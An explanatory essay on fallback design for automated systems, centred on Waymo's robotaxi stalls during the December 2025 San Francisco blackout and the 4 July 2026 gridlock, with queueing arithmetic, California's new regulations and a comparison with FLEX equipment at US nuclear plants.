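For road vehicles, the usual fallback is to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, describes this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. To reach it, a car needs working brakes and steering, a suitable place to stop within reach, and enough perception to find that place. The place also has to stay safe while the car is stopped, so a car can wait for hours on a hard shoulder but not on a level crossing.

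Under SAE J3016's levels of automation, a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Smith argues that a car belongs at level 3 if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, until remote help arrives. He says he has pushed for four years to give the minimal risk condition a "floor", a minimum standard that a stop would have to meet.

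An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so it needs a fallback that keeps it flying. One such design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the machine, although nobody can fully verify it. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can prove it is safe under stated assumptions. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller when necessary. Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example, because its secondary flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

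The decision module has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose a car's simple controller only brakes in a straight line. At speed *v* and deceleration *a*, it needs a distance of

*v*²/(2*a*)

At 15 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 22.5 metres. If the module checks the road ten times a second, the car can travel 1.5 metres between checks, so the module must switch to the simple controller before the clear road ahead falls below 24 metres. On ice, the deceleration might be only 1.5 metres per second squared and the braking distance 75 metres. The proof of safety would still be mathematically correct, but the car would crash because the proof assumed a dry road. The simple controller can also fail if it gets its data from the same faulty sensor as the complex one.

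A machine in reduced operation keeps working, but more slowly or with fewer functions. A satellite in safe mode typically turns its solar panels toward the Sun, switches off its instruments and waits for commands. The machine has to detect which functions it has lost and have enough energy to keep the others running. Reduced operation can protect against causes of failure that nobody has identified. At half the speed, the car on ice would stop in about 19 metres, so a switch at 24 metres would be early enough even though its designers had not allowed for ice. But slowing down on a motorway has its own risks.

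An autonomous system can get an answer from a person only if it has a working link, someone is free to respond, there is time to wait, and the system will accept the answer. It may also need a particular person. The Malaysian newspaper The Star reported in February 2026 that only Waymo's Event Response Team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle remotely. Waymo counts this team among its roughly 70 remote assistants, so only some of them could do this for the whole fleet.

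### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's (2026) filing of 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, gives the fullest account of what its cars did. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits until someone answers.

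Asking assistants for confirmation worked for several hours. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days after the outage began, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But from about 5 PM, requests for confirmation far exceeded their usual number and the assistants fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion.

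*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, on behalf of the agency and the fire, police and emergency management departments. The table combines the two filings.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | Waymo's cars detect the first dark signals |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo in the way |
| About 3:00 PM | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
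| About 5:00 PM | Requests for confirmation outrun the remote assistants |
| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 PM | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the route to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the recall |
| 6:00–8:00 PM | The city receives the largest number of reports about robotaxis |

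Suspending the service did not clear the streets immediately. City staff identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymos blocking public transport. These figures probably understate the problem because staff were busy with the emergency, but they also include some disruption that the blackout itself would have caused. The car at the substation was in the way almost three hours before the backlog began, so slow answers from remote assistants cannot explain every obstruction.

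Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked him to get the cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

At a city hearing in March, Waymo managers gave two reasons for not suspending the service sooner, according to The Voice of San Francisco: PG&E had been too optimistic about when power would return, and Waymo's protocol was to let passengers finish their trips. Both reasons make sense in a short outage, but this one was long, and Waymo's cars stayed on the road as the queue for help grew.

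### Where the figures come from

Waymo's January filing counted nearly 1,600 stops, a figure that news reports and officials often cite as the number of stalled cars. They also often cite about 60 cars that people had to move by hand. Waymo initially claimed that the data were confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company's representative told regulators only of a "small number of instances" in which cars obstructed emergency vehicles.

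The filing reports 1,593 stops between noon and 11 PM among the 829 Waymo cars that spent time in the affected area. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, was therefore wrong to describe the total as "over 1500 robotaxis". Under the Commission's definition, a stop counts if it lasts at least two minutes and the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo notes that not all of the stops were at dark signals and that the total may include cars held up by ordinary traffic.

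The second figure is an inference. Waymo wrote that over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself and that its staff or others retrieved the rest manually. SFMTA took 4 per cent of 1,593 and concluded that there could have been up to 64 retrievals. By the March hearing, SFCTA's summary gave the number as "at least 63", and ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* gave it as more than 60. But if the share was over 96 per cent, there were at most 63 retrievals. About 60 is a reasonable estimate, but it includes cars that had already parked out of the way of traffic.

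### How a queue gets out of control

An example with invented rates shows how remote help can work well for hours and then fail quickly. Suppose 70 assistants take 30 seconds over each request. Together they clear 140 requests a minute, so at 130 a minute most cars get an answer soon. If requests arrive at a rate λ and the assistants clear them at a lower rate μ, the number waiting after *t* minutes is

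(λ − μ)*t*

The assistants can handle 140 requests a minute, so at 200 a minute the backlog grows by 60 a minute. Waits pass two minutes within the first five minutes of the surge. After half an hour, 1,800 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait 1,800/140, or about 13 minutes. If requests then fell to 100 a minute, the assistants would need another 45 minutes to clear the backlog. Either 30 more assistants or 30 per cent fewer requests would have prevented it.

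The actual rates in San Francisco must have been different. A waiting car makes no new requests, so 829 cars could not build up a backlog of 1,800. If the 7,000 crossings were spread evenly over the six hours from noon, there were only about 20 a minute. Seventy assistants could have handled that at 30 seconds each, even if every crossing had needed a confirmation. The requests may have come in bursts, or most assistants may have been busy with other cities and problems. Each request may also have taken far longer than 30 seconds. At five minutes per request, 70 people can clear only 14 a minute. Waymo's filing doesn't give the figures needed to choose between these explanations.

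Smith suggests that delays could also have grown because some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering the second car in a line achieved nothing until the first had moved. A company that treats each request separately may use its assistants' time on cars that cannot move yet. Smith also considers whether the blackout had cut the wireless link, as other experts suspected in the first days. Waymo's later account points to overload, although some cars may have lost contact as well.

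### Criticism and Waymo's changes

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Waymo's filing largely supports him, because the cars generally recognised the dark signals but there were too few people to answer the cars' requests. But the cars were also designed to wait at a junction until someone answered. A time limit, after which a car looked for a place to park, might have kept more junctions clear.

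Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Axios that the event was "not an edge case", since California often loses power. In a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail, she said the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman want operators to meet extra permit requirements when their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman worries more about an earthquake, and has suggested that Waymo hold disaster drills and invite city officials.

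Waymo called the outage a "novel challenge" in its filing. It said in its blog post that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Those outages were poor evidence about a larger one, because how a queue behaves below capacity shows little about how it will behave above capacity. Cummings and Waymo can both be right, because power cuts are common in California but one on this scale was new to a robotaxi fleet of this size.

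The company has since added an alert that sounds when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, a fleet-level version of the novelty detectors described earlier. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. In the queue example, reducing requests this way is as effective as hiring many more assistants, but it means that cars cross dark junctions with fewer human checks. At the March hearing, Waymo's Sam Cooper admitted that the company had communicated poorly with the city and said that it now keeps a line open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

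### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

The next large test was the traffic after San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks. More than 100,000 people came for the show, which organisers launched from the closed Golden Gate Bridge. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymos got stuck. Some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow truck.

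Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion", and the robotaxis were not the only cause. Barmann (2026) notes in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that more people than expected came to the city, many in their own cars. The article is mainly about a letter in which Uber blamed Waymo, but Uber competes with Waymo for passengers. The clearest evidence that the robotaxis made the traffic worse comes from one junction. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) relays a San Francisco Chronicle report that a line of Waymos stood behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Human drivers slowly realised that the line wasn't moving and overtook it one car at a time.

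Many people nearby also reported losing mobile phone service. Nobody has published evidence that the Waymos lost their connection too, but Koopman pointed out that a car without communications can't get help. He added that even with a connection, a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once. The blackout fixes would have done little here, because the traffic lights had power.

The flat batteries show that a stopped car is not necessarily in a stable state. If a stationary car's computers, sensors and air conditioning together draw 3 kilowatts, three hours in a jam use 9 kilowatt-hours, a tenth of a 90-kilowatt-hour battery. A car that enters the jam with less charge than that will become an obstacle that no remote assistant can move. Operators could keep a larger reserve, but each car would then spend more of its day charging.

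### New rules in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for autonomous vehicles, adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026. Its announcement, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), sets out several duties that correspond to what went wrong in December:

- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
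- When local emergency officials close an area electronically, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.
- First responders must have access to a manual override, so that they can move a car themselves.
- Remote staff must meet licensing and training standards.

The department can also limit the size of a company's fleet, or where and in what weather it operates. According to Digital Policy Alert, the emergency provisions came into force on 1 July, three days before the gridlock. Mayor Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that the manual overrides on Waymo's cars had reportedly not worked as designed on 4 July. His letter asks for a working override and proof that autonomous vehicles can handle large incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Waymo replied that it had supported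 some of the city's biggest events and would keep working with city agencies.

The 30-second rule directly addresses the 53-minute call. The two-minute rule is harder to satisfy in an emergency, because a company can send the order in time and still have cars that cannot receive it or are stuck in traffic. The announcement mentions no minimum number of remote assistants and no time limit for answering a car's request for help, so a company could answer every firefighter promptly and still leave its cars waiting 15 minutes for assistance.

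In February, San Francisco's SFMTA asked the California Public Utilities Commission to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and exercises with city agencies to test them. Waymo had argued in its January filing that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues for that proceeding to address. The Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, covers exemptions, permits, airports and specially built vehicles, but not emergency planning. The Commission can vote on it on 8 October at the earliest. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey has asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate remote assistance.

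### Fallbacks that share a cause with the failure

In both events, several fallbacks depended on something that the event itself had taken away or used up.

| Fallback | What it depended on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a remote assistant | Enough free staff | Many cars asked at once |
| Returning to a depot | Power at the depot | The blackout also hit Waymo's facilities |
| Waiting in the road | Battery charge | The 4 July jam outlasted some batteries |
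| Calling the company | A free line | Dispatchers waited on hold |
| Moving the car by hand | A working override | Overrides reportedly failed on 4 July |

A fallback should not share the cause of the failure it covers. With the depots, the shared cause was physical, and an engineer could have found it by checking which substation supplied them. The assistants' equipment, by contrast, apparently worked, and they could have helped any single car, but there were too few of them to help every car at once. A beta factor for one car and its assistant would miss this, because the chance of getting help depends on how many other cars need it.

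### FLEX equipment at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have fallbacks designed around this principle. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid. The emergency diesel generators started as intended, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded nearly all of them, along with electrical panels and some of the batteries. Three reactors melted down. The plant had several backups, but most were in places the same water could reach.

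In March 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare for losing all alternating-current power and their normal source of cooling water at the same time. The industry's response, called FLEX, assumes this has happened, so planners do not have to predict the cause. In the first hours, operators rely on installed equipment such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. They then connect portable pumps and generators kept on site, either protected from floods and earthquakes or stored in separate locations. Finally, two national centres, in Memphis and Phoenix, send larger equipment, which is meant to arrive within 24 hours.

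A plan based on which function is lost, rather than on what caused the loss, can still work when the cause is unprecedented. A portable generator can charge a plant's batteries whether the usual power supply was disabled by a flood, a solar storm or a mechanism that nobody has described. A plant with more than one reactor also needs enough equipment for all of them at once, a capacity that Waymo's pool of assistants lacked.

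This protection is expensive. The nuclear industry estimates that it spent about $4 billion on changes after Fukushima, including FLEX, or roughly $40 million per reactor. Much of the equipment may never be used outside of tests. A robotaxi company would not need anything on that scale, but it would have to pay for similar idle capacity: assistants on call, spare battery charge, tow trucks, and depots with their own generators.

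FLEX also doesn't work against every cause. The equipment has to survive the event, and workers have to move it, possibly through debris, and connect it before the batteries run out. If the batteries last eight hours and the work takes six, an obstruction that adds three hours defeats the plan. The connection points and the pipes beyond them must also be intact. Planners therefore still need to estimate how high a flood or how strong an earthquake could be. In 2019 a divided Nuclear Regulatory Commission dropped a proposed general requirement to protect the equipment against newly recalculated hazards, leaving such cases to be decided plant by plant.

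No American plant has yet had to rely on FLEX to prevent a meltdown, so the evidence for it comes from drills, tests and analysis. Its last stage, like remote assistance, could fall short if many sites needed help at once. The two national centres each hold five sets of equipment and keep four ready to send, so eight sets are available for more than 50 plants. That is ample for a flood or a tornado at one site. If a solar storm cut power to a large part of the country for weeks, more than eight plants could need help, and the rest would have to manage with what they had on site.
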